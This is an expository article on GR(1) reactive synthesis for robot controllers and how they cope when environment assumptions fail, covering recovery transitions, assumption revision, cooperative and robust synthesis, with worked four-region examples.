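# Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit on robot controllers that recover when environment assumptions fail

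## Why a proven robot controller depends on assumptions about its environment

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a logical specification. An engineer specifies what a robot must do and how its surroundings may behave, and an algorithm either returns a controller that satisfies the specification or reports that none exists. Unlike most hand-written control code, the controller comes with a proof of correctness. But the proof holds only if the surroundings behave as specified, and people, doors and other machines on a factory floor may behave differently.

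Kai Weng Wong, Rüdiger Ehlers and Hadas Kress-Gazit asked what a robot should do when its assumptions about the environment fail. Kress-Gazit is a professor at Cornell University, where her group, Verifiable Robotics, works on synthesis for robots and where Wong completed a doctorate with her in 2018. Ehlers wrote the open-source synthesis tool Slugs with Vasumathi Raman. *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events* (2014), by Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit, addresses the problems that users may not know what to assume about the environment and that an assumption that looked sound may fail while the robot is running. It introduces recovery transitions, which let the controller continue after an input that the assumptions ruled out, and environment characterization, which revises the assumptions from what the robot observes. The three later published a journal article,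 *Resilient, Provably-Correct, and High-Level Robot Behaviors* (2018), in IEEE Transactions on Robotics.

### From specification to controller

Synthesis begins by discarding most of the physical detail. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, divided a mobile robot's floor plan into cells and gave each cell a proposition, a statement that is true only when the robot is in that cell. Each action has a proposition that is true while the action is running. Each sensor has one too, so a camera's image is reduced to "person seen" or "no person seen". The model already depends on an assumption about the world, that the sensors are perfect.

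Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds statements about whole runs of the robot from these propositions. If p is a proposition, ○p means that p is true at the next step, □p that it is true at every step, and ◇p that it is true now or at some later step. □◇p means that p is true infinitely often.

Synthesis from unrestricted LTL takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Roboticists therefore mostly use a fragment called Generalized Reactivity(1), or GR(1), for which the time is only singly exponential in the number of propositions. A GR(1) specification has the form

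(init_e ∧ safe_e ∧ live_e) → (init_s ∧ safe_s ∧ live_s)

The left side holds the environment assumptions and the right side the system guarantees, and each side has the same three parts. Initial conditions must hold at the start. Safety conditions, written □(...), must hold at every step. Liveness conditions, written □◇(...), must hold infinitely often. A safety assumption may constrain the next sensor values based on the current sensor values and the robot's current actions, but it may not refer to the robot's next action, because the robot senses before it acts.

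The algorithm treats this formula as a game between an environment player and a robot player. A position in the game is one assignment of true or false to every proposition. At each step the environment picks new sensor values that respect the safety assumptions, and the robot answers with outputs that respect the safety guarantees. A player with no legal move loses. If play goes on for ever, the robot wins in either of two ways: it reaches all its goals infinitely often, or the environment reaches one of its own goals only finitely often. Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, write the set W of positions from which the robot can force a win as

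W = νZ. ⋀ⱼ μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. EnfPre((Z′ ∧ gⱼ) ∨ Y′ ∨ (¬aᵢ ∧ X′))

Here gⱼ is the robot's j-th goal and aᵢ is the environment's i-th goal. EnfPre gives the set of positions where the robot can answer any legal environment move with a legal reply that produces one of the transitions in the brackets. A primed set stands for the transitions that lead into that set. The symbol ν computes a set by starting with every position and discarding the ones that fail, while μ starts with none and adds the ones that succeed. The formula therefore accepts a reply if the robot reaches the current goal and lands in a position from which it can still win (Z), gets closer to the goal (Y), or stays in a waiting zone (X) while some environment goal has yet to occur. Waiting lets a robot stand at a closed door until it opens, but allowing it also creates a loophole.

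The positions in W are the winning states. If the starting position is one of them, the specification is realizable, and the algorithm extracts a controller with a finite set of states and a rule for moving between them. The rule determines the next state and the robot's outputs from the current state and the new sensor values. The controller works through the robot's goals in order, then starts again from the first. The rule only has to cover inputs that the assumptions allow.

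### A robot, an obstacle and four regions

Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024) use a small example in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*. A workspace has four regions: Assembly, Aisle, Walkway and Loading. The robot starts in Assembly and must reach Loading without ever sharing a region with an obstacle, which starts in Walkway. The robot's only skill, move₁, is a low-level routine that takes it from Assembly through Aisle to Loading.

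Two objects and four regions give eight input propositions, such as robot_Assembly and obs_Walkway, and the one skill gives one output. The no-collision requirement is □¬(robot_r ∧ obs_r) for every region r. The destination, in GR(1) style, is □◇robot_Loading. The user also assumes that the obstacle is static:

□(obs_Walkway → ○obs_Walkway)

The assumption is that if the obstacle is in Walkway now, it will still be there at the next step. The problem is then easy, and the synthesized controller runs move₁.

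Without the assumption, an obstacle may enter Aisle and stay there, and then no controller can bring the robot to Loading without a collision. The specification is therefore unrealizable. Most interesting tasks need assumptions about the environment for the same reason. *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (2021) gives a driving example in which a robot must avoid a human in the next lane. Synthesis fails because the human can always move into the robot's lane. Similarly, a robot that patrols two rooms joined by a door needs the assumption that the door is open again and again.

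In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) show how software can sometimes compute an assumption that makes an unrealizable specification realizable. They try to keep the assumption weak, although finding the smallest set of liveness assumptions is NP-hard. An assumption found this way is based on what the controller needs, so it is not guaranteed to hold in a real corridor. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, raise the same concern about hand-written assumptions, since the pressure to get a realizable specification can lead engineers to describe the environment less faithfully.

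### When the obstacle moves

Suppose the robot has started move₁ but is still in Assembly, and the obstacle moves from Walkway to Aisle. At that step obs_Walkway is true and ○obs_Walkway is false, so the formula inside the □ is false. Because □ covers every step of the run, one false step makes the whole assumption permanently false, even if the obstacle moves back a second later.

The specification is an implication, and an implication with a false left side is true whatever stands on the right:

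| Assumptions | Guarantees | Specification | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold | hold | true | The obstacle stays in Walkway and the robot reaches Loading |
| hold | fail | false | The obstacle stays in Walkway and the robot never reaches Loading |
| fail | hold | true | The obstacle enters Aisle and leaves again; the robot waits, then reaches Loading |
| fail | fail | true | The obstacle enters Aisle and the robot drives into it |

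Only one row of the table counts against the controller. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, present the same table as a payoff matrix, with 0 for that row and 1 for each of the others. These payoffs give a synthesis algorithm no basis for choosing the patient robot over the one that collides.

GR(1) tools protect safety requirements, such as the no-collision rule, against only some broken assumptions. They read the arrow as a strict implication. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) explains what this means for Slugs: the robot must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its initial and safety assumptions, even if a liveness assumption fails later. If the user had assumed only that a door keeps opening, and the door stayed shut, the robot would still have to avoid collisions. The static-obstacle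 assumption, however, is itself a safety assumption, so the protection ends at the step on which the obstacle moves.

The proof remains true when an assumption fails, because it shows only that the controller satisfies the guarantees in every run where the assumptions hold. A run in which the obstacle enters Aisle breaks an assumption, so it is not a counterexample. Fixing the synthesizer would not help, since it has no bug here, and running it again on the same specification would return an equally correct controller that relies on the same assumptions. In *Synthesis for Robots*, Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018) make a broader version of this point about the whole field. They note that correctness holds at the model's level of abstraction, and that what happens on the physical robot depends on how well the model matches reality.

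Inspecting the controller by eye is not much protection against a false assumption either. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) assumed that whenever their forklift turned, the next reading from its distance sensor would show no obstacle. They inspected the synthesized controller and found nothing wrong. But when they ran it, the forklift turned ninety degrees in a corner of the room, met the other wall, and stopped.

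### Winning by breaking the assumptions

In the four-region example, the robot does not cause the failure. But under the truth table, a controller also wins the game if it forces the environment to violate an assumption, and it then has no further obligations. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises a victory provided that none of the team's players gets injured, then injures one in the closing minutes.

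In their formal version, the environment is assumed to make infinitely many requests but never to repeat a request before it receives a grant. The system must guarantee a grant at the step after each request. If the system never grants anything, the environment cannot make another request after its first without breaking an assumption, so it cannot satisfy both. Under a plain implication, this useless system is correct. Strict implication rules it out, because the system breaks a safety guarantee before the environment breaks any safety assumption. But if the guarantee is only to grant every request eventually, the system counts as correct again, because an eventual grant is never overdue at any particular step.

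In practice, synthesis tools do produce controllers that keep the environment from meeting the user's assumptions. In one experiment by Ehlers and colleagues, a robot patrols between two cells of a 15-by-8 grid that it shares with a moving obstacle. The user assumes that the obstacle eventually moves away if the robot stays next to it for long. From many positions, the standard controller drives the obstacle into a corner and holds it there instead of heading for its goal. The obstacle then cannot move away as the assumption requires.

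Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, got similar behaviour from Slugs in a six-cell maze. The robot has to keep visiting two of the corners, and the user assumes that the obstacle, another robot, keeps visiting the other two. Once the obstacle has left the lower left corner, Slugs' controller parks the robot there for ever. The obstacle can no longer return to that corner, so the assumption fails and the controller satisfies its specification without the robot visiting its own goals again. The controller is using the waiting option from the formula for W, and nothing requires that the wait can end.

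Bloem and colleagues set out four goals for a good system, and standard synthesis meets only the first. *Be Correct* means that the system satisfies its guarantees whenever the assumptions hold. *Don't be Lazy* means that it satisfies them as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even after an assumption has failed. Their example is an air-traffic system specified for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. If too many planes arrive, the specification permits the system to serve none of them, although ignoring one plane or answering a little late would be better. *Never Give Up* applies when no controller can satisfy the guarantees in every environment. The system should still try, because the real environment may be less hostile than the worst case, but a standard synthesizer just reports "unrealizable". *Cooperate* means that the system lets the environment meet the assumptions,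 or helps it do so.

Cooperative synthesis addresses the last of these. Ehlers and colleagues require every point of every run to have some continuation in which all the assumptions hold. Since the controller is also correct in the ordinary sense, the guarantees hold along that continuation too. They change the standard algorithm in two ways. They delete every robot move that would leave the environment without a legal response, and they add conditions to the formula for W so that every waiting zone has a way out and every environment goal stays reachable. The robot may still corner the obstacle for a while, but it must eventually let the obstacle leave.

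This takes more computation. On the 15-by-8 grid, the time to check realizability rose from 0.7 to 1.2 seconds. On a 32-by-32 maze with about two million game positions, it rose from 24.5 to 454.5 seconds, though the complexity class stayed the same. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) extends the idea to full LTL and ranks different degrees of cooperation, but with the doubly exponential complexity of that logic.

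An engineer cannot get the same effect by adding another line to the specification. Majumdar and colleagues, who have their own algorithm for keeping the environment's liveness goals within reach, explain that a GR(1) formula is evaluated on one run at a time, while this requirement concerns the other runs that remain possible from each point. An engineer can, however, test for the danger beforehand. Conner and colleagues replace the robot's guarantees with a liveness goal that is impossible to meet and check whether the robot can still win. If it can, it must be winning by keeping the environment from meeting its assumptions. In their tests, they also found controllers for realizable specifications that entered cycles from which the intended goal was out of reach. They recommend auditing every synthesized strategy before it runs on a robot.

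A cooperative controller would not have helped the robot in Assembly, though. The robot had done nothing to drive the obstacle into Aisle, and a cooperative controller has the same conditional guarantee as an ordinary one. Once the obstacle has moved, the robot needs a controller that is not lazy.

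## Controllers that recover from temporary violations

An ordinary synthesized controller has no rule for inputs that the assumptions exclude, so Meng and Kress-Gazit define its transition function as partial, meaning that some inputs lead to no next state. The robot in Assembly receives such an input when the obstacle moves from Walkway to Aisle. The software running the controller may then stop the robot or leave move₁ running, and the synthesis proof does not cover either choice.

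Bloem and colleagues, in their 2014 survey of ways to handle assumptions, expect that removing an assumption before synthesis will rarely work, because engineers usually add one only when synthesis needs it. Without the static-obstacle assumption, no controller can be guaranteed to reach Loading. But a task that needs an assumption may not need it at every step. For example, a robot already in Loading is not hindered if the obstacle then moves into Aisle. Wong and colleagues therefore keep the assumption and add recovery transitions to the controller, so that the robot can make progress toward its goals after a violation "whenever possible".

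### Computing recovery transitions

The survey by Bloem and colleagues gives the condition for adding a recovery transition. The robot must have a reaction to the forbidden input that preserves its ability to satisfy all its guarantees over the whole run, provided that the environment goes back to satisfying the assumptions. In the GR(1) game, this becomes a test on single steps. Let v be the current position, x′ the new sensor input and y′ the robot's reply. The controller can have a recovery transition from v on input x′ if some reply y′ satisfies

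v ∈ W ∧ ¬safe_e(v, x′) ∧ safe_s(v, x′, y′) ∧ (x′, y′) ∈ W

where safe_e and safe_s stand for the conditions inside the □ operators. The first two parts describe the situation: the robot was in a winning state, and the input breaks a safety assumption. The third part requires the reply to satisfy every safety guarantee at this step, and the fourth requires the new position to be a winning state too.

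Recovery transitions must satisfy every safety guarantee in the specification, because a guarantee of the form □(...) is false for the whole run if it fails once. They therefore cannot allow a brief collision in exchange for a faster route, and they must also follow rules such as moving only between adjacent regions. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Kress-Gazit's group, likewise describes the earlier controllers as able to maintain safety constraints during temporary violations of environment assumptions.

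A synthesizer can run this test once it has computed W, which it already needs to decide whether the specification is realizable. For each controller state and each excluded input, it looks for a suitable reply and adds a transition if it finds one. The transition may lead to a position that the robot never reaches while the assumptions hold, such as the robot in Assembly with the obstacle in Aisle. The controller then needs extra states, with ordinary rules for continuing from there. Because every position in W is winning for all the robot's goals, the robot can keep pursuing its current goal. The synthesizer does all this before the robot starts, so it doesn't have to run again when a violation occurs.

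Slugs has a plugin that computes controllers with recovery transitions. It handles violations of safety assumptions when the robot can compensate for them. The plugin is restricted to safety assumptions because a robot can observe their violation at a particular step, as an input that should not have occurred. It can never observe the violation of a liveness assumption this way, since a door that has stayed shut for an hour may still open in the next minute. A synthesizer therefore has no forbidden input to which it could attach a recovery transition.

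The test also has a weakness that comes from W. In the standard game, the robot wins if the environment has no legal move left, so W includes positions from which the assumptions can never hold again. A transition into such a position passes the test, but this guarantees nothing useful, because every later input will violate the assumptions again. Testing against the winning states of cooperative synthesis would exclude these positions.

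### One route or two

The four-region workspace can illustrate the test, although this calculation is not one of Wong and colleagues' demonstrations. The calculation needs the static-obstacle assumption to cover every region r, as □(obs_r → ○obs_r). The formula for Walkway alone does not constrain an obstacle already in Aisle, which could then enter the robot's own region without violating the assumption. The calculation also assumes that the robot can abandon move₁ while it is still in Assembly. Meng and Kress-Gazit's system likewise ends a skill early when it detects a violation.

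Suppose first that the robot has a second skill, move₂, which takes it from Assembly through Walkway to Loading. At the start the obstacle is in Walkway, so the controller runs move₁. The obstacle then moves to Aisle, which breaks the assumption. The robot can respond by switching from move₁ to move₂. The switch is safe because the robot and the obstacle share no region at this step. If the assumption holds from then on, the obstacle stays in Aisle and the robot reaches Loading through Walkway. The new position is therefore winning, and the synthesizer can add the transition.

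If the only route is through Aisle, the robot can still avoid a collision for the moment by waiting in Assembly. But the obstacle may now stay in Aisle for ever without breaking the assumption again, and the robot would then never reach Loading. The position is not winning, so waiting does not count as recovery.

The result also depends on where the robot is and where the obstacle goes:

| Robot's position | Obstacle moves from Walkway to | Robot's routes | Safe reply | Recovery transition |
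|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Aisle | Aisle and Walkway | Switch to move₂ | Yes |
| Assembly | Aisle | Aisle only | Wait | No, because Aisle may stay blocked |
| Assembly | Loading | Either set | Wait | No, because Loading may stay blocked |
| Aisle | Aisle | Either set | None | No, because the collision has already happened |
| Loading | Aisle | Either set | Stay | Yes, because the robot is at its goal |

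In the fourth case, the violation itself breaks a guarantee. The no-collision rule concerns the positions of the robot and the obstacle. Both are sensor inputs, so choosing a different skill cannot change them once they have arrived.

Whether the robot can recover also depends on how the assumption is written. Suppose the user had written □obs_Walkway, which says that the obstacle is always in Walkway, instead of saying that it stays wherever it is. The two versions are equivalent until the assumption is violated, because the obstacle starts in Walkway. But once the obstacle has moved to Aisle, the only legal next input under □obs_Walkway has it back in Walkway. The robot with one route can then wait a step and run move₁, so its position is winning and the synthesizer can add a recovery transition. However, the robot is guaranteed to reach Loading only if the obstacle goes back. An engineer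 who checks whether a controller can recover from a violation therefore also needs to check what the assumptions imply about the world afterwards.

### If violations stop, continue or recur

If every violation so far in a run has had a recovery transition, the robot has kept all its safety guarantees and is in a winning state. If the violations then stop and the liveness assumptions hold, the robot also reaches each of its goals infinitely often. The delay doesn't invalidate the proof, because a liveness guarantee requires only that the robot keep reaching each goal, however late it first does so.

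If violations never stop, the robot can remain safe without making progress. Suppose the obstacle moves to Aisle whenever the robot with two routes is about to take the Aisle route, and to Walkway whenever it is about to take the other. Each move violates the static-obstacle assumption, and each has a recovery transition because the other route is free. The robot never collides with the obstacle, but it never leaves Assembly. A recovery transition need not bring the robot closer to its current goal and can even increase the remaining distance. Such increases only delay the robot if there are finitely many of them, but infinitely many can prevent it from ever reaching its goal.

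A single lasting change can have the same effect. Under □obs_Walkway, an obstacle that moves into Aisle and stays there violates the assumption at every step, so the robot with one route keeps waiting in Assembly, safe but making no progress. Under the other wording, the obstacle violates the assumption only once, and the robot has no recovery transition.

The robot keeps completing its task despite repeated violations of the environment assumptions if each violation has a recovery transition and the robot can reach its next goal before the following violation. But safety is no longer guaranteed from the first violation without a recovery transition, even if the robot recovered from earlier violations or the environment later satisfies the assumptions again.

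A related analysis, *Identifying and exploiting tolerance to unexpected jumps in synthesized strategies*, models disturbances as unexpected jumps to other states of a GR(1) controller. It shows that the resulting sequence of states can still satisfy the specification despite a certain number of jumps, and proposes algorithms for increasing this tolerance.

Recovery transitions do not change how the controller behaves before anything goes wrong. Bloem and colleagues call the approach best effort. The synthesizer adds recovery where it can, but does not choose the controller's normal behavior to make recovery possible more often. For example, a robot might be able to reach its goal through either of two corridors, only one of which has a side exit. Both routes satisfy the specification if nothing blocks them. The synthesizer may pick the corridor without the exit, and then find no recovery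 transition for an obstacle that appears ahead.

### Planning for a fixed number of violations

Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu (2014) make this choice part of the synthesis problem, using a property called k-resilience that Huang and colleagues had defined earlier. In the GR(1) version that Bloem and colleagues describe, the system must satisfy its guarantees as long as no more than k violations of safety assumptions occur between violation-free periods that are long enough for it to recover. Meng and colleagues summarize the same limit as a fixed number of consecutive violations, separated by violation-free intervals.

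The total number of violations has no limit. With k = 1, the environment may break an assumption once, satisfy its assumptions long enough for the system to recover, then break the assumption again, and repeat this forever. The system must still meet all its guarantees, including its liveness goals. This requirement no longer applies if a second violation occurs before the system has recovered.

Ehlers and Topcu obtain such systems by modifying the specification and running a standard GR(1) algorithm on it. Slugs includes a script that performs this kind of modification, separate from its plugin for recovery transitions. A system may tolerate violations of some assumptions but not others, and making it more tolerant of violations of one assumption may make it less tolerant of violations of another. The method therefore gives the engineer all the Pareto-optimal choices, meaning those in which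 tolerance for violations of one assumption cannot increase without reducing it for another.

This property is stronger than what recovery transitions provide, but it is achievable for fewer tasks. In the four-region workspace, a single violation of the static-obstacle assumption can put the obstacle in the robot's region, or in Loading, where it may then stay. No controller can satisfy the guarantees after either move, whichever routes the robot has, so none is resilient to even one arbitrary violation of that assumption. Recovery transitions still cover cases where the obstacle moves somewhere less harmful.

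Earlier, Topcu and other colleagues took a third approach, which the survey by Bloem and colleagues also covers. Before synthesis, their algorithm weakens the safety assumptions as far as GR(1) allows without extra output signals, and in smaller pieces than a person would normally write. The resulting controller tolerates any behavior that the old assumptions excluded but the new ones permit, however often it occurs. It is not guaranteed to tolerate behavior that the new assumptions still exclude.

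### Allowing a finite number of errors

The methods described so far require the robot to keep its guarantees during the violations they cover. Robust synthesis permits some failures but requires the system to recover from them. In *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012) call a system robust if a finite number of safety-assumption violations causes only a finite number of safety-guarantee violations. The guarantee violations must then eventually stop, but the definition doesn't limit how many can occur or set a deadline for them to stop.

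Their example is an arbiter, a circuit that gives two clients access to a shared resource. It must grant every request at the next step and must never grant both clients access at once. The user assumes that the clients never make simultaneous requests. One correct controller responds to a simultaneous request by permanently refusing all requests. A robust controller makes one unavoidable error by dropping one of the two requests, but it grants the other and works normally once the simultaneous requests stop.

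To synthesize such controllers, RATSY, the tool that the paper extends, solves a game with two conditions. The first encodes the ordinary liveness requirement. One counter advances through the environment's liveness assumptions as each comes true, and another does the same for the system's liveness guarantees. If the environment completes its list infinitely often, the system must complete its own infinitely often too. The second condition is

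□◇¬ok_s → □◇¬ok_e

where ¬ok_s records a system error and ¬ok_e an environment error. Infinitely many system errors are acceptable only if there are infinitely many environment errors.

In simulations, the systems usually needed one error or none to recover from one environment error. The price was in synthesis time and in the size of the circuit, measured in lines of the hardware language Verilog:

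| Clients | Time, ordinary | Time, robust | Lines, ordinary | Lines, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 s | 0.15 s | 85 | 501 |
| 5 | 0.18 s | 11.13 s | 324 | 5,614 |
| 10 | 0.81 s | 3,485 s | 1,072 | 90,215 |
| 15 | 3.30 s | 26,172 s | 2,215 | 6.2 million |

For 15 clients, the robust version took more than seven hours.

In *Synthesizing robust systems*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) require a system to return to normal operation with as few errors as possible after a temporary violation of a safety assumption. This is stricter than only requiring the errors to end. If a liveness assumption is violated, the system must instead fulfil as many of its guarantees as possible.

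The usefulness of these guarantees depends on how much harm an error does. An arbiter that drops one request causes a short delay. The 2012 definition would permit a controller that drives the robot with only the Aisle route through the occupied Aisle and then keeps it in Loading, because the collision lasts only finitely many steps. A recovery transition cannot do this, because it must preserve the no-collision rule at every step. That robot can reach Loading safely only if the obstacle leaves or the robot gets another route.

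## Revising the assumptions from what the robot observes

A recovery transition gets the robot past a violation but leaves the assumption unchanged. If the obstacle in the four-region workspace keeps moving between Walkway and Aisle, every move violates the static-obstacle assumption, and the controller continues to rely on a false assumption. Environment characterization revises the assumption. It also gives a starting point to users who do not know what to assume, because Wong and colleagues begin with a set of candidate assumptions and update it whenever the robot observes a violation.

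### How a revision works

The synthesizer first builds a controller that relies on the candidate safety assumptions. While the robot runs, a monitor checks each pair of successive sensor readings against them. When a pair violates an assumption □ψ, the procedure replaces that assumption with

□(ψ ∨ τ)

where τ describes the transition that the robot has just observed. The synthesizer then runs again, and the robot carries on with the new controller if there is one. Meng and Kress-Gazit give the rule in this form for their own later system, which follows environment characterization but also records the robot's action in τ. The original procedure uses only the sensor inputs.

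For the obstacle's move from Walkway to Aisle, τ is obs_Walkway ∧ ○obs_Aisle if it records only the obstacle's position. The static assumption for Walkway becomes

□((obs_Walkway → ○obs_Walkway) ∨ (obs_Walkway ∧ ○obs_Aisle))

which simplifies to

□(obs_Walkway → ○(obs_Walkway ∨ obs_Aisle))

An obstacle in Walkway may now stay there or move to Aisle, but it still cannot move to Assembly or Loading. If the user made the static assumption for every region, an obstacle in Aisle must stay in Aisle.

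The run so far satisfies the revised assumption, so the guarantee applies again for a controller synthesized from that assumption. Such a controller exists if the robot in Assembly also has the route through Walkway, because the robot can again switch to that route.

Revision can only weaken assumptions, so it cannot help if the initial candidates are too weak for the synthesizer to find a controller. A strong candidate, such as "nothing in the workspace ever moves", gives the robot a controller at once, but the robot then detects each mistake through a violation. If the candidates are so strong that no environment could satisfy them, the environment player has no legal move and any controller wins.

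### At most twelve revisions

Each revision allows a transition that the assumptions previously excluded, so the process must eventually end. With four regions, there are 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs of current and next obstacle positions. The static assumption already allows the four pairs in which the obstacle stays put. If each revision allows at least one new pair, there can be at most 16 − 4 = 12 revisions, or n(n − 1) for n regions.

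The bound depends on how much τ records. If τ also includes the robot's position, there are 16 joint positions and 256 ordered pairs of them. The static assumption excludes 192 of these pairs, so the robot might need 192 revisions. Each revision also permits less. It allows the obstacle's move into Aisle only in the situation where the robot saw it, with the robot in Assembly, whereas a revision that leaves out the robot's position also allows the move when the robot is about to enter Aisle. With m unrestricted yes-or-no sensors there are 4^m pairs of readings, so the bound soon becomes too large to be practical as m grows.

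The bound doesn't guarantee that the robot ends up with a working controller. Every revision adds moves for the environment player but none for the robot, so the robot's chances of winning from a given position can only stay the same or get worse. Once the specification is unrealizable from that position, it stays so through all later revisions of this kind. After all twelve revisions, the obstacle may move anywhere at any step, including into the robot's own region, and no controller can rule out a collision.

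With only the Aisle route, the specification is unrealizable after the first revision because the obstacle may stay in Aisle, and the remaining eleven revisions cannot make it realizable.

### Asking the user for a liveness assumption

At this point the procedure needs the user. As Meng and Kress-Gazit describe the earlier method, the user handles this case by adding the liveness assumption

□◇¬obs_Aisle

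so that the obstacle is out of Aisle again and again. The robot waits until the obstacle has moved away and then resumes move₁.

Analyzing why synthesis failed can point to such an assumption. When a specification is unrealizable, the synthesizer can compute a counterstrategy, a way for the environment to defeat every controller. *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* (2014) uses counterstrategies to generate two kinds of revision. If the counterstrategy forces the robot into a position with no safe move, the method adds conditions that exclude the transitions leading there. If the robot always has a safe move but cycles without reaching its goal, the method adds a liveness assumption that breaks the cycle.

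The blocked robot can wait safely in Assembly, but it stays in a cycle as long as the obstacle is in Aisle. A new safety assumption that forbids the obstacle to enter Aisle wouldn't help, because the robot has just seen the obstacle do so. The liveness assumption □◇¬obs_Aisle avoids this problem because no finite set of observations can contradict it.

It can contradict the other assumptions, though. The first revision changed the static assumption for Walkway and left the one for Aisle alone:

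□(obs_Aisle → ○obs_Aisle)

The obstacle is in Aisle now, so under this assumption it is there at the next step, and the one after that, and so on for ever. It can never be out of Aisle again, and □◇¬obs_Aisle is false in every run that keeps the safety assumptions. The specification is then satisfied vacuously. The synthesizer reports success and may return a controller that waits in Assembly for the rest of time. The four combinations, starting with the robot in Assembly and the obstacle in Aisle, are:

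| Obstacle's allowed moves from Aisle | Liveness assumption | Synthesis | Robot with only the Aisle route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | None | Unrealizable | No controller |
| Stay | □◇¬obs_Aisle | Realizable, but vacuously | May wait for ever |
| Stay or go to Walkway | None | Unrealizable | No controller |
| Stay or go to Walkway | □◇¬obs_Aisle | Realizable if the robot can react in time | Waits, then reaches Loading |

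So the user has to both allow a departure from Aisle and assume that departures keep happening. The robot has not yet observed a departure from Aisle, and the loop would not have added one.

Here, unlike in the earlier cases of the cornered obstacle and the parked robot, the robot does nothing to break the assumption. Cooperative synthesis would still reveal the mistake by returning no controller, because no continuation satisfies all the assumptions. Bloem and colleagues describe another check, which swaps the players' roles and tests whether the environment can meet its assumptions whatever the robot does. They consider this condition rather strong. Maoz and Ringert's *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (2016) gives a method for finding the lines at fault, which computes a minimal set of assumptions that let a controller win by making them fail. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics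 for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, by Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, adds quick heuristics for detecting specifications that allow this.

Whether "in time" in the last row holds depends on the model. If the controller chooses the robot's next region after seeing the obstacle's new position, the robot can enter Aisle when it is empty and leave at the next step. In Meng and Kress-Gazit's encoding, the robot's position is a sensor input that can change at the same step as the obstacle's position. The robot and the obstacle could then enter Aisle together, and the user would need at least one further assumption to rule that out.

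□◇¬obs_Aisle also sets no minimum length for the obstacle's absences. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, had to deal with this in a model of a mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, and clearing the water takes two steps of pumping. To guarantee that high water always clears eventually, they added

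□◇(¬methane ∧ ○¬methane)

which provides two methane-free steps in a row, again and again. Without it the specification was unrealizable, because methane could persist for ever.

### Giving up a guarantee instead

The same work automates the loop. When the monitor detects a violation, the system pauses, and a program that learns logical rules from examples proposes weaker assumptions. A GR(1) synthesizer then checks whether the revised specification is realizable. If it is not, the program uses the counterstrategy to weaken the guarantees. At this stage, Wong and colleagues' procedure would instead ask the user for a stronger assumption and leave the task unchanged.

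The original specification for the mine-pump model assumed that methane and high water never occur together. When they did, the two pumping rules conflicted, and the repair removed the duty to pump when methane was present. The team then used the repaired specification to build a shield, a component that overrides a learning agent's actions when they would break the rules. In tests where the original assumption failed, agents with this adaptive shield satisfied the repaired guarantees in every run, while a controller synthesized from the original specification never did. The team also ran tests in the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. When oxygen began to fall faster than the specification assumed, the repair kept the oxygen rule and dropped only the diving goals that had become impossible. The team warns that searching for repairs may be slow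 for large specifications.

Whether it is acceptable to drop a guarantee depends on the guarantee, and an automatic repair can drop more than it needs to. In their 2026 article, Georgescu and colleagues give the example of a bus arbiter whose specification includes the assumption □a, that the bus is never locked. One guarantee forbids the arbiter to grant access while the bus is locked. When the bus did lock, an earlier repair method removed both the assumption and this guarantee, so the specification no longer depended on the lock. Two other repairs would have kept every guarantee. One assumes that the bus locks only when no client has access. The other weakens □a to □◇a, so that the bus may lock but always becomes available again.

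Weakening "always" to "again and again" in one step combines the revision with the liveness assumption and leaves no old safety condition to contradict, but it does not transfer directly to the obstacle. Replacing □obs_Walkway with □◇obs_Walkway would let the obstacle go anywhere between visits to Walkway, including into the robot. Admitting one observed transition at a time is slower but keeps the rest of the safety assumption, which the robot needs to avoid collisions.

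### Violations that teach too late, or not at all

Environment characterization learns only from violations that have already occurred, so the first one it learns from may be an accident. If the obstacle moves into Aisle while the robot is there, the procedure records that transition only once the two have collided. Even after observing the obstacle move from Walkway to Aisle, the robot still relies on the assumption that the obstacle never moves from Walkway to Loading.

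A single event can also weaken the assumption too much, because the weakening rule doesn't distinguish rare events from recurring ones. If a worker once pushes the obstacle into Aisle by hand, the revised assumption allows that move from then on, and the task may stay unrealizable even if this never happens again. An engineer could reasonably let recovery transitions handle the first occurrence and revise the assumption only after several, though this would mean knowingly keeping a false assumption for longer.

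The monitor compares propositions with formulas, so it can only detect a violation that changes some proposition. If the camera misses the obstacle in Aisle, obs_Aisle stays false and the violation doesn't trigger a revision.

Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues (2022), in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, define this gap precisely. Synthesis establishes that the discrete assumptions imply the discrete goals. An engineer can apply this result to a real mission only if the discrete assumptions hold whenever the real-world ones do, and achieving the discrete goals achieves the real ones. If a real-world assumption fails and the mission fails with it, the user may still believe that the mission succeeded, which they call a silent mission failure.

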